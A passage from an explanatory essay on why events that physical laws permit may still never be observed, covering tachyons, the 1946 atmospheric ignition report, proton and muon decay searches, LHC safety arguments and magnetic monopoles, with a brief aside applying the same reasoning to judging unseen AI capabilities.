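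By the 1950s this was the law of baryon conservation. It agrees with every observation so far, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, since Stueckelberg introduced the law to fit the observations. Physicists now see it as an accident of which particles are in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their forces. As Takhistov explains, the law isn't built into the theory, but none of the basic interactions those particles can have breaks it. Even the Standard Model predicts violations, though they would have been common only in the extreme heat of the early universe.

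Grand unified theories, which treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as aspects of a single force, generally require protons to decay, but nobody has seen one decay. Someone who applied the maxim to the proton in 1955 would have concluded that it must last forever, while someone who accepted a grand unified theory in 1980 would have concluded that it must decay.

Other supposed laws turned out to be false. Physicists used to assume that if a process is possible, its mirror image is too, until Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues showed in 1957 that this isn't true of radioactive beta decay. Physicists fell back on a weaker rule, that the mirror image is possible if you also swap matter for antimatter. In 1964 James Christenson, James Cronin, Val Fitch and René Turlay found that particles called neutral kaons break that rule in roughly one decay in 500, so rarely that a sample of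 a hundred decays would probably show no exceptions.

### Tachyons

Feinberg also gave the tachyon its name, in 1967. The standard argument against faster-than-light particles uses Einstein's formula for the energy of a moving object:

E = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²)

As the speed v approaches the speed of light c, the energy grows without limit, so nothing can accelerate past c. But a particle that moved faster than light from the moment of its creation would never have to cross the barrier. Above c the square root is an imaginary number, and the energy comes out real if the mass is imaginary too. With m = iμ, the formula becomes

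E = μc² / √(v²/c² − 1)

A tachyon's imaginary mass is less absurd than it sounds, because nobody could ever bring the particle to rest and weigh it. It would speed up as it lost energy, and slowing it down to c would take infinite energy, which is strange but consistent with the formula.

Experimenters at Princeton searched for electrically charged tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light, by looking for the light these should give off in a vacuum, much as a supersonic aircraft produces a boom. They found none. Feinberg and others then checked photographs of particle collisions for missing energy and momentum that would fit a neutral tachyon, and also found none. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, but the team later traced the result mainly to a badly connected fibre-optic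 cable.

Meanwhile, theorists came to understand the imaginary mass differently. In quantum field theory particles are ripples in fields, and in units where c and Planck's constant are 1, a ripple with an imaginary mass obeys

ω² = k² − μ²

where ω is its frequency and k is larger for shorter waves. For long waves the right-hand side is negative, so ω is imaginary, and the ripple grows exponentially instead of oscillating. The field is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, but no signal in it outruns light. A simple example is a field φ with potential energy

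V = −½μ²φ² + ¼λφ⁴

At φ = 0 the field sits on top of a hill in its potential, and it rolls down until φ² = μ²/λ. The curvature of the potential there is +2μ², so ripples around that point are ordinary particles with a real mass. The Higgs field, which gives many other particles their mass, settled into its present state in much the same way.

A few theorists still try to build a consistent theory of faster-than-light particles, but most physicists now take an imaginary mass as a sign that they have described a field in the wrong state. The solutions Bilaniuk and Sudarshan pointed to satisfy the equations of relativity, but relativity alone wasn't enough to determine whether they describe particles.

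### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy released would make more of them fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had no experimental data to rule it out before the first test in July 1945.

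Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946. A nuclear fire in the air can spread only if it releases energy faster than it loses it. To estimate the energy released, they considered two nitrogen nuclei fusing into magnesium and helium, which releases 17.7 MeV. They didn't know the true reaction rate, so they assumed a pessimistically high one, in which every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei causes fusion and releases the full 17.7 MeV. To estimate the energy lost, they calculated how much the hot electrons would give off as X-rays, which would escape because air is transparent to them.

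The safety factor, the ratio of energy loss to energy gain, was above 1 at every temperature but fell to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees.

A factor of 1.6 leaves little margin, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, below the dangerous temperature. The hot region would also need a radius of 57 metres to stop the helium nuclei before they escaped. Heating that much air to the dangerous temperature would take more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if it burned with perfect efficiency, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Still, the three physicists acknowledged a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and they asked for more work because of the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

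In experiments in the 1950s, according to Wiescher and Langanke, Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

Bethe rejected the popular story that the physicists went ahead because they put the risk below three in a million: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the story to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. In a 1946 article, reprinted as Bethe (2020), Bethe made a separate argument based on stars. Even at 20 million degrees, the basic hydrogen reaction would take billions of years to use up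 a star's hydrogen, so it is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10^17.

Bethe was right that the air would not ignite, but the 1946 report was a better model of how to judge a danger. Where a number was unknown, the report used one that made the danger look worse, so better measurements were likely to show less danger. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did the opposite with lithium, making an assumption that understated the danger.

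### Time crystals

Physicists can also read too much into a proof that something is impossible. The atoms in an ordinary crystal form a pattern that repeats in space, even though the laws of physics are the same everywhere. In 2012 Frank Wilczek proposed that matter might also form patterns that repeat in time, so that a system in its lowest-energy state, with nothing pushing it, might repeat a motion forever. Haruki Watanabe and Masaki Oshikawa proved in 2015 that this can't happen in the lowest-energy state or in thermal equilibrium if the forces between the particles weaken fast enough with distance.

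The proof doesn't cover a system that is pushed repeatedly, because such a system isn't in equilibrium. In 2016 theorists worked out that if the pushes come at regular intervals, the system can settle into a motion that repeats less often than the pushes, such as once every two pushes. Christopher Monroe's group at the University of Maryland made such a system from a chain of ten ytterbium ions, and Mikhail Lukin's group at Harvard made another from about a million defects in a diamond. Both groups published their results in 2017.

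In the Maryland experiment, laser pulses flipped the ions' spins, which behave like tiny magnets, so the spins returned to where they started after every second pulse. Any spin flipped twice would do the same. But when each pulse turned the spins slightly too little, the interacting ions still repeated exactly every two pulses, whereas a lone spin would gradually fall out of step with the pulses. Physicists call the system a crystal because of this rigidity.

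One can fairly object that a driven time crystal isn't what Wilczek proposed, and that the theorem still forbids what he proposed. A driven time crystal is useless to anyone who hoped for motion without a drive, but it suits someone who wants matter that holds a steady rhythm despite imperfect pulses.

### Permitted and forbidden AI capabilities

No future discovery in physics can show that nature forbids what people already do, but claims about abilities nobody has yet shown are more like the claim about tachyons. Nielsen's recipes for ruin may be consistent with everything biologists know today and still fail because of something they don't know. Claims that a theorem rules out a capability need the same care as the time-crystal proof. For example, even if a theorem shows that no program can do a task in every case, an AI system might still be able to do it in the cases that matter.

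People also argue that if no AI system has ever done a certain thing, something must prevent it. This argument was strong for muons because Feinberg had calculated how often the decay should occur. No comparable theory predicts how often an AI system of a given size should show a given dangerous capability, so the capability's absence so far is much weaker evidence of a barrier.

The method of the 1946 report carries over to some AI risks. If the worry is that an AI system could guess the forgotten password to the locked file, the search would take about 10^14 years even at an absurd 10^18 guesses a second. But that calculation rules out only guessing, just as the three physicists' calculation couldn't rule out some other way for the air to burn.

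## Why a permitted event may never happen

Physicists have known since 1998 that a muon can decay into an electron and a photon, but under the known laws this decay is so rare that nobody will ever see it. The second and third steps of the inference explain why. An event needs some chance of happening on each trial, and if that chance is small enough, the event can take more trials than anyone will ever get.

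### Where the rate comes from

In Richard Feynman's version of quantum theory, a particle going from one place to another has no single route. To find the chance that it arrives, a physicist considers every path it could take, including absurd ones, and draws an arrow for each. For a particle moving freely, the arrows all have the same length, but each one's direction depends on the action, a quantity calculated from the motion along the path. The arrow for a path with action S is the complex number e^(iS/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The physicist then lays the arrows head to tail. The arrow from the start of the chain to its end is the amplitude, and the square of its length gives the probability.

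Decays work in much the same way, except that a "path" is a series of steps in which particles appear, combine and vanish, and some arrows are much shorter than others. A decay never happens if no path leads to it, but if even one does, the amplitude is normally not zero and the decay happens at some rate. This is the best reason to believe the totalitarian principle about particles.

Permitted events normally happen, but not always, because the arrows for the different ways an event can happen may cancel. For example, light that passes through two narrow slits leaves dark stripes on a screen in places that either slit alone would light up. If all the arrows for a process cancel exactly, it never happens, and if they nearly cancel, it happens only rarely.

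A permitted process can have almost any rate above zero. Uranium-238 and polonium-212 both decay by emitting an alpha particle, which is made of two protons and two neutrons. In both nuclei the particle has too little energy to get over the barrier that holds it in, but under quantum theory it has a small chance of passing through. Polonium's alpha particle has about twice the energy of uranium's. Half of any sample of polonium-212 decays within 0.3 millionths of a second, while half of any sample of uranium-238 takes 4.5 billion years to decay, about 5 × 10^23 times as long.

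### How many trials it takes

If an event has a chance p on each trial, and the trials don't affect one another, the chance that it happens at least once in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pn). For something that could happen at any moment, such as a radioactive decay, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−rate × exposure). An event with a one-in-a-million chance per trial has about a 1 percent chance of happening in ten thousand trials, 63 percent in a million, and 99.3 percent in five million.

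The formula also gives an upper limit on the chance of an event that has not yet been seen. If the event fails to happen in n trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n, because a higher chance would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. For 90 percent confidence, which particle physicists often use, the limit is 2.3/n. More trials without a success lower the limit but never bring it to zero.

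All this assumes that the chance stays the same. If it changes from period to period, the Borel-Cantelli lemmas apply. If the chances for all periods, continued without end, add up to a finite total, the event will almost certainly happen only a finite number of times, possibly zero. If the total is infinite and the periods are independent, the event will almost certainly happen infinitely many times.

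Suppose that the chance in period n is 1/n², starting from n = 2, so it is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The event is possible in every period. The chance that it hasn't happened by period N is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/N²) = (N + 1)/(2N)

Each factor equals (n − 1)(n + 1)/n², so nearly everything cancels when we multiply them, and the product approaches one half as N grows. The event therefore has an even chance of never occurring, even though it is possible in every period. The chance that it happens by period 10 is 45 percent, and all later periods together add only another 5 percentage points.

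If the chance in period n is 1/n instead, the probability of no event by period N is 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows, so the event is bound to happen. In both examples the chance falls towards zero without reaching it. People who say that a technology will arrive "eventually" are assuming that its yearly chance doesn't shrink too fast. If the chance is 10 percent this year and halves every year, perhaps because researchers lose interest, the probability that the technology ever arrives is only about 19 percent. Bostrom's argument for the technological completion conjecture avoids this problem because he expects general progress to make a neglected technology easier to develop.

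The formula can also go wrong when the same unknown affects every trial. Suppose there is an even chance that an undiscovered law forbids an event, and that if no law forbids it, the event happens on average once in a thousand trials. The average chance per trial is then 1 in 2,000, and putting that into the formula gives a near-certainty that the event happens within a million trials. The right answer is 50 percent, because the event will almost certainly happen if no law forbids it, but no number of trials will produce it if one does.

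### Waiting for a proton to decay

Proton decay may be a case like that. In a grand unified theory, the quarks inside a proton can turn into a positron and an antiquark by exchanging a very heavy particle, usually called X. A proton has nowhere near enough energy to make a real X, which therefore appears only as a step along a path. The arrow for that path shrinks with the square of X's mass, M. Since the probability is the square of the amplitude, the decay rate falls as the fourth power of M and the lifetime grows in proportion:

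lifetime ≈ M⁴ / (α²m⁵)

Here m is the proton's mass, α is the strength of the unified force (about 1/40), and the speed of light and ħ are set to 1. This rough formula gives about 5 × 10^31 years if M is 10^15 GeV, and 5 × 10^35 years if M is 10^16 GeV. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (Liu, Terada and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range, 10^15 to 10^16 GeV, for the energy at which the forces merge in typical theories. A tenfold uncertainty in M makes the waiting time uncertain by a factor of ten thousand.

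The simplest theory, minimal SU(5), predicts a proton lifetime between 10^30 and 10^32 years, according to *Search for Proton Decay via p→νK⁺ using 260 kiloton·year data of Super-Kamiokande* (2014), and experiments in the United States and Japan have ruled out that range. Liu and colleagues report that the simplest version with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that would give every known particle a heavier partner, has failed too. More elaborate theories survive, some because they put the unification energy higher. This can be legitimate, since a theory with different particles has a different unification energy, but it means that no experiment can rule out the whole family of theories.

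The best limits come from Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of very pure water 1,000 metres under a mountain in Japan. More than 11,000 light sensors face the water. A charged particle that moves faster than light does in water gives off a cone of light, which the sensors record as a ring. The main decay that many theories predict turns a proton into a positron and a neutral pion, which move off in opposite directions, and the pion immediately turns into two photons. The positron and both photons leave rings, so the decay would be easy to recognise. The main events that can look similar are collisions of neutrinos from the atmosphere.

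In *Search for proton decay via p→e⁺π⁰ and p→μ⁺π⁰* (2020), Takenaka, Abe and colleagues found no p→e⁺π⁰ decays in the standard part of the tank and concluded that the proton's lifetime for this decay is above 2.4 × 10^34 years. A human body contains about 2 × 10^28 protons, so the chance that any of them decays this way in an 80-year life is below 1 in 10,000.

Taniuchi, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Search for proton decay via p→e⁺η and p→μ⁺η*, looked for decays that produce an eta meson instead of a pion. Their exposure was 0.373 megaton-years, equivalent to watching 373,000 tonnes of water for a year, and their limit was 1.4 × 10^34 years. We can check how many decays that lifetime would have meant:

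1. A water molecule has ten protons, two in its hydrogen and eight in its oxygen.
2. A megaton of water contains about 3.3 × 10^34 molecules, and so 3.3 × 10^35 protons.
3. Multiplying by 0.373 gives an exposure of about 1.25 × 10^35 proton-years.
4. Dividing by 1.4 × 10^34 years gives about 9 decays.

If the detector recorded every decay, the chance of it seeing none would be about 1 in 7,000. But real detectors miss many decays. If this one detected a quarter of them, the expected number seen would be a little over 2, and the chance of seeing none would be about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent that corresponds to a limit with 90 percent confidence.

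A proton might decay in many other ways, and each needs its own search. *Search for proton decay via p→e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p→μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, 2026) reports the first search at Super-Kamiokande for decays that produce two neutral pions. *Search for nucleon decay via p→νπ⁺ and n→νπ⁰* (Jung, Abe and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for decays into a neutrino and a pion.

| What the proton becomes | Exposure (megaton-years) | Lifetime is above (years) | Source |
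|---|---|---|---|
| Positron and neutral pion | 0.450 | 2.4 × 10^34 | Takenaka and colleagues |
| Positron and eta meson | 0.373 | 1.4 × 10^34 | Taniuchi and colleagues |
| Positron and two neutral pions | 0.401 | 7.2 × 10^33 | Abe and colleagues |
| Positron and an invisible particle | 0.401 | 1.7 × 10^33 | Liu and colleagues |
| Neutrino and charged pion | 0.484 | 3.5 × 10^32 | Jung and colleagues |

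The search with the largest exposure in the table set the weakest limit. The neutrino escapes undetected, so researchers have only the pion to distinguish a decay from background events that look like one. A 2014 search for the same decay set a slightly stronger limit, 3.9 × 10^32 years, with about a third of the exposure. The new analysis allowed for more sources of error, and more exposure adds background events as well as chances to see a decay.

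Suppose the proton's true lifetime is 10^36 years. Taniuchi and colleagues' exposure would have contained about a tenth of a decay on average, so their results would look just as they do. But the observable universe holds something like 10^80 protons, so about 10^44 of them would decay every year, and the maxim would be true of protons even though physicists might never find out.

### A wait of 10^39 years

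The muon's missing decay is rare because of a near cancellation. In the path Feinberg considered, the muon briefly becomes a W boson and a neutrino. The neutrino is a mixture of three states with different masses, so there are three paths. If the masses were equal, the three arrows would cancel exactly and the decay would be forbidden. The masses differ, but only slightly compared with the mass of the W. The remaining amplitude is proportional to the difference between the squares of two neutrino masses, divided by the square of the W's mass. That ratio is about 4 × 10^-25 at most, and the probability depends on its square. With the other factors included, about 1 muon in 10^54 should decay this way.

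The MEG II experiment in Switzerland looks for the antimatter version of this decay, in which a positively charged muon becomes a positron and a photon. It stops muons in a thin target and looks for a positron and a photon that leave at the same moment, in opposite directions, with equal energy. *New limit on the μ⁺→e⁺γ decay with the MEG II experiment* (Afanaciev, Baldini and colleagues, 2025) covers about 3.5 × 10^14 muons stopped in 2021 and 2022. After allowing for everything the detector misses, this was equivalent to watching 1.34 × 10^13 muons with a perfect detector. The team found no excess over the background and put the share of muons that decay this way below 1.5 × 10^-13. (The 2.3/n rule gives 1.7 × 10^-13.) *Searching for Charged Lepton Flavor Violation* (2026), a review from October, still lists this as the world's best limit.

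The limit is more than 10^41 times higher than the expected share. Aoki, Baldini and colleagues (2025), in *Charged Lepton Flavour Violations searches with muons*, give the experiment's normal rate as 4 × 10^7 stopped muons a second. At that rate the average wait for one such decay would be

1 / (4 × 10^7 × 10^-54) = 2.5 × 10^46 seconds

or nearly 10^39 years, even with a perfect detector. That is more than 10^28 times the age of the universe. An upgraded beam at the same laboratory should deliver more than 10^10 muons a second, which would cut the wait to around 3 × 10^36 years.

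Stronger beams eventually stop helping because most of the background comes from a positron and a photon that happen to coincide but come from two different muons. Doubling the beam intensity doubles the number of true decays but quadruples the number of these coincidences (Aoki et al.).

Natural muons on Earth have also been too few to make the decay likely. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, make about one muon a minute for every square centimetre at sea level. Over the Earth's history that comes to roughly 10^34 muons, so the chance that even one of them decayed into an electron and a photon is about 10^-20. But the decay must have happened somewhere, because just after the big bang muons were about as common as photons, and there were enough of them to make up for a chance of 10^-54 per muon. A believer in the temporal principle of plenitude can therefore count this decay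 as a success, although nobody could have observed it.

Physicists run the experiment because the known laws make the decay so rare that a single convincing event would be evidence of new physics. An undiscovered heavy particle, for example, could let the decay happen in another way and raise its rate enormously.

### Rare events that people did see

With enough exposure, physicists have found events almost as unlikely as the ones they have missed. At CERN, the NA62 experiment studies a decay in which a positively charged kaon turns into a pion, a neutrino and an antineutrino. The Standard Model predicts that this happens to about 8 in 10^11 kaons. Neither neutrino leaves a trace, so the team measures the incoming kaon and the outgoing pion and works out what must be missing. Kaons decay into a charged pion and a neutral pion about two billion times as often. To reject these decays, the team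 looks for the photons from the neutral pion, which go undetected only about once in 80 million times.

In *Measurement of the branching ratio of the K⁺→π⁺νν̄ decay* (2026), the NA62 collaboration reports an exposure equivalent to 5.93 × 10^12 kaon decays in 2023 and 2024. The team used a prediction that about 500 of these would be K⁺→π⁺νν̄ decays. The detector and selection rules keep about one in 22 of those, so the team expected to detect 23, along with 12 background events, which are other events mistaken for the rare decay. They found 33 events in total. The data collected since 2016 contain 84 events, of which the team expects about 30 to be background.

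Using data up to 2022, the team estimated the share of kaons that decay this way at 13 × 10^-11. With twice as much data, the estimate is now 9.6 × 10^-11, give or take 20 percent, which is closer to the prediction. The experiment stops taking data this year, and *New measurement of BR(K⁺→π⁺νν̄) at the NA62 experiment* (2026) gives an expected uncertainty of 15 percent for the full dataset.

Xenon-124 is an even better example of how a large number of atoms can make a rare event observable. Its nucleus can capture two of the atom's own electrons at once, turning two protons into neutrons and releasing two neutrinos. In 2019 the XENON collaboration reported in *Nature* that it had seen this about 126 times in XENON1T, its dark matter detector in Italy. It measured a half-life of about 1.8 × 10^22 years, over a trillion times the age of the universe. But a tonne of ordinary xenon contains about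 4.4 × 10^24 atoms of xenon-124, so around 170 of them decay every year. The same process is permitted in argon-36, but *Search for two-neutrino double electron capture in ³⁶Ar with the DarkSide-50 detector* (2026) gives a much longer predicted half-life.

| Event | Chance per trial | Trials | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| NA62's kaon decay, 2023–2024 | 8.4 × 10^-11 per kaon decay | 5.9 × 10^12 | about 500 |
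| Xenon-124 capture, one tonne of xenon for a year | 3.9 × 10^-23 per atom per year | 4.4 × 10^24 | about 170 |
| Proton decay, if the lifetime is 1.4 × 10^34 years | 7 × 10^-35 per proton per year | 1.25 × 10^35 | about 9 |
| Muon to electron and photon, MEG II, 2021–2022 | 10^-54 per muon | 3.5 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^-40 |

The expected numbers of events do not account for losses in the detector. They are similar even though a xenon atom's chance of decaying in a given year is about two trillion times smaller than a kaon's chance of decaying in the rare way NA62 studies.

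### Disasters that would already have happened

Exposure can also be evidence of safety. Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), some people feared that it would make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Others worried that empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state, and that a collision could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would spread and destroy everything in its path. Physicists thought these disasters extremely unlikely, but it is hard to prove that the laws of nature forbid them.

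Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, pointed out that when a cosmic ray with an energy of 10^17 electronvolts or more hits the atmosphere, the collision is at least as violent as one in the LHC. About 5 × 10^-14 of these rays arrive per square centimetre per second. Over the Earth's whole surface and lifetime, that comes to more than 3 × 10^22 collisions, while about 10^17 were expected at each of the LHC's two largest detectors. The Earth has therefore already had the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the area, has had about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10^31. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s)>14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives a separate count of 6 × 10^22 collisions for the Earth.

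The Earth's own record does not provide enough reassurance. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 programmes without a disaster show only that the chance of disaster per programme is probably below 3 in 100,000. That limit is far too high when everyone on Earth is at stake, so the argument also needs evidence from the stars.

The old trials also have to resemble the new one. A cosmic ray strikes a target nearly at rest, so whatever it makes keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, and a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun however fast it started. A neutral one might escape both, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop it, and they still exist. This kind of reassurance is harder to get for a new AI system, because years of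 experience with weaker systems don't test abilities those systems lacked.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal critique, objects that the safety review claimed more than the analysis it relied on. In that analysis, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano conceded that they could not guarantee the Earth would trap such black holes in every scenario. The review, which Mangano also co-wrote, nevertheless offered the Earth's survival as proof of safety. The criticism is fair for the passage about the Earth, but it has less force against the review as a whole, which relies on the dense stars for the difficult case.

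Counting our own survival as evidence of safety has a subtler problem. Nobody lives on a destroyed planet, so anyone who looks back will find that their planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this in 2005 against the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American machine that had by then been running for five years. They avoided the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 a year.

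Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, took this episode as a warning about all such calculations. A safety report can give only the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the chance we actually want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The same applies to Bethe's remark that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible", which lowers the report's figure to zero but leaves the risk from a possible flaw in the reasoning.

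A 1 in 1,000 chance that a scientific argument is flawed is a reasonable guess, and perhaps a low one. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The original RHIC argument took about 30 steps to show that the risk was below 2 × 10^-9 a year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of failing somewhere.

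The weak point in the argument of "Probing the Improbable" is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the machine dangerous, and in the RHIC case the estimated risk fell after the correction. "Probing the Improbable" accepts that the number is hard to choose, but argues that the stakes are too high to choose it carelessly. If society would tolerate no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15 percent, and that would need a justification. The paper also applies the method to itself. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that its argument is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

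Calculating a smaller probability doesn't fix this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^-40, but almost any argument has a far greater chance of containing a mistake. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses helps much more, and the case for the LHC's safety includes some arguments of this kind. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost at once, though nobody has observed this. If they don't, whatever stops them from evaporating would probably also stop them from losing their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have been accumulating inside the Earth and the Sun for billions of years.

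## Why the way of producing a thing matters

The chance per trial depends on the method. The thief with the stolen bank card, for example, is more likely to get the PIN by watching the owner enter it than by guessing. Magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, are a far more extreme example. Most theories that predict them predict composite ones, and on the usual estimate, having to assemble such a particle cuts its chance of appearing in a proton collision by a factor of about 10^238. But the cooling of the early universe could have made the same particles in huge numbers.

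### Dirac's argument

Cutting a bar magnet in half gives two shorter magnets, each with a north and a south pole. In 1873 James Clerk Maxwell assumed that single poles don't exist, and quantum mechanics at first seemed to explain why. It describes a magnetic field B using another quantity, the vector potential A, where B = ∇ × A. The lines of such a field never begin or end, but they would have to begin or end at a single pole.

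Rajantie (2024), in *Magnetic monopoles*, describes how Dirac got round this in 1931. Imagine a magnet so long that its far end is infinitely distant, and so thin that it is just a line. Its near end looks exactly like a monopole. Only the line of magnetic flux that feeds it gives it away, because an electron that passes around the line has the arrow for its path turned through an angle of 4πeg/ħc, where e is the electron's charge, g is the strength of the pole and c is the speed of light. But if that angle is a whole number of full turns, 2πn, the arrow ends up where it started and no experiment can detect the line. This gives Dirac's quantisation condition:

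eg = nħc/2

The smallest magnetic charge that Dirac's theory allows, now called the Dirac charge, is about 68.5 times the charge of the electron. Two opposite poles of that strength would attract each other about 4,700 times as strongly as a proton and an electron at the same distance. Kragh notes that Dirac used this strong attraction to explain why nobody had seen the poles apart.

By the same condition, if even one monopole exists, every electric charge must be a multiple of ħc/2g. Charges do come in multiples of a fixed unit, and in 1948 Dirac knew of no other explanation for this. He had proved that quantum mechanics is consistent with monopoles if charge comes in such units, but he had not proved that any exist.

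Grand unified theories later gave another explanation of why charge comes in fixed units, but they contain monopoles too. Gerard 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov independently worked out this type of monopole in 1974. It is a stable knot in the theory's fields, and physicists call it composite because it amounts to a great many particles bound together. In a typical grand unified theory it would have a mass of about 10^17 GeV, or nearly a fifth of a microgram, while the LHC's proton collisions reach only about 14,000 GeV.

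### Monopoles from the early universe

In the 1970s, Tom Kibble worked out how nature could have made such knots without collisions. Mavromatos, Sarkar and Theodosopoulos (2026) explain the mechanism in *Self-Gravitating Magnetic Monopoles and Dyons in String-Inspired Models*. As the universe cooled, a field similar to the Higgs field rose from zero to a fixed strength and took on a direction in an abstract space. Regions too far apart for light to have travelled between them took on directions independently. Around some points the directions all happened to face outwards, like a hedgehog's spines. No smooth change could make them all point the same way, so the field had to stay at zero in the middle, forming a knot called a monopole. A crude estimate is about one monopole for every independent region.

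That is far too many, because grand unified monopoles in such numbers would outweigh everything else in the universe. The favoured solution is cosmic inflation, a burst of expansion that would have spread them so thinly that there may be none in the part of the universe we can see. Gould, Ostrovskiy and Upreti (2025), in *The next frontiers for magnetic monopole searches*, point out that monopoles could also be missing because the universe never got hot enough after inflation to form them as it cooled. Failing to find ancient monopoles therefore can't show that nature forbids them.

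### Rocks, cosmic rays and colliders

Physicists have looked for monopoles in Moon rocks, meteorites, seawater and iron ore by passing samples through a superconducting coil. A monopole would leave a current in the coil that never dies away, whereas the effects of an ordinary magnet's two poles cancel out. *Magnetic monopoles* (Mitsou, 2026), a review of the searches, gives an upper limit of about one monopole per 10^29 protons and neutrons, or about six per tonne of rock.

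On 14 February 1982, Blas Cabrera's coil at Stanford registered a jump of the size that a magnetic monopole with one Dirac charge would cause. It was the only such event in 151 days, and a mechanical disturbance could have caused it. MACRO, a large detector under an Italian mountain, later searched with several million times the exposure and found no monopoles. If Cabrera's event had been typical of what passes through the Earth, MACRO should have recorded millions. Other researchers relied on a long exposure instead of a large detector, checking 460-million-year-old mica for the damage a passing monopole would have left.

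| Search | What it could detect | Upper limit on the flux, per cm² per second per steradian |
|---|---|---|
| MACRO | Slow, very heavy monopoles | 1.4 × 10^-16 |
| Ancient mica | Slow, very heavy monopoles | 10^-17 to 10^-16 |
| Pierre Auger Observatory, Argentina | Monopoles extremely close to the speed of light | 2.5 × 10^-21 at best |
| Super-Kamiokande | Monopoles in the Sun that make protons decay | 6.3 × 10^-24 at a thousandth of the speed of light |

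MACRO's limit means that no more than about two monopoles a year cross an area the size of a football pitch. Super-Kamiokande's limit is much lower, but it holds only if monopoles trigger proton decay, as many of those predicted by grand unified theories should.

At the LHC, physicists look for lighter monopoles, which some newer theories allow at masses of about 900 GeV and up. It isn't certain that physics permits them. *MoEDAL-MAPP* (Ellis, Mavromatos and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence, but not a complete proof, that one version would survive small disturbances. The general-purpose detector ATLAS has excluded masses up to 3,700 GeV in proton collisions, and MoEDAL, an experiment designed for monopoles, has excluded masses up to 4,200 GeV for some magnetic charges.

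Those limits depend on a formula for how often colliding protons would make monopoles, and Rajantie warns against taking the limits literally. The standard method adds smaller and smaller corrections, but a monopole interacts so strongly with light that the corrections probably get larger instead. The formula also treats the monopole as a point, which may be a much bigger problem if the monopole is composite.

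### The factor of 10^-238

Andrzej Drukier and Shmuel Nussinov argued in 1982 that particle collisions would almost never make a composite monopole. The version in Alexandre and Mavromatos (2026), *Magnetic-monopole resummation justifies perturbatively calculated collider production cross sections*, goes roughly like this:

1. A composite monopole contains about 2/α quanta, mostly W bosons and charged Higgs particles, all in one coherent arrangement. Since α is about 1/137, that is about 274 of them.
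2. The collision begins with only two particles. Each quantum that has to be emitted multiplies the amplitude by about √(4πα), or 0.3, which is very roughly 1/e (here e is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms).
3. The amplitude therefore contains a factor of about e^(−2/α).
4. The probability is the square of the amplitude, so it contains a factor of about e^(−4/α), or 10^-238.

Rajantie explains the same factor in terms of order and disorder. A collision with enough energy can produce a spray of hundreds of particles in an enormous number of ways, but the particles almost never form the one pattern that makes a monopole. That outcome is less likely than shuffling a pack of cards into perfect order three times in a row.

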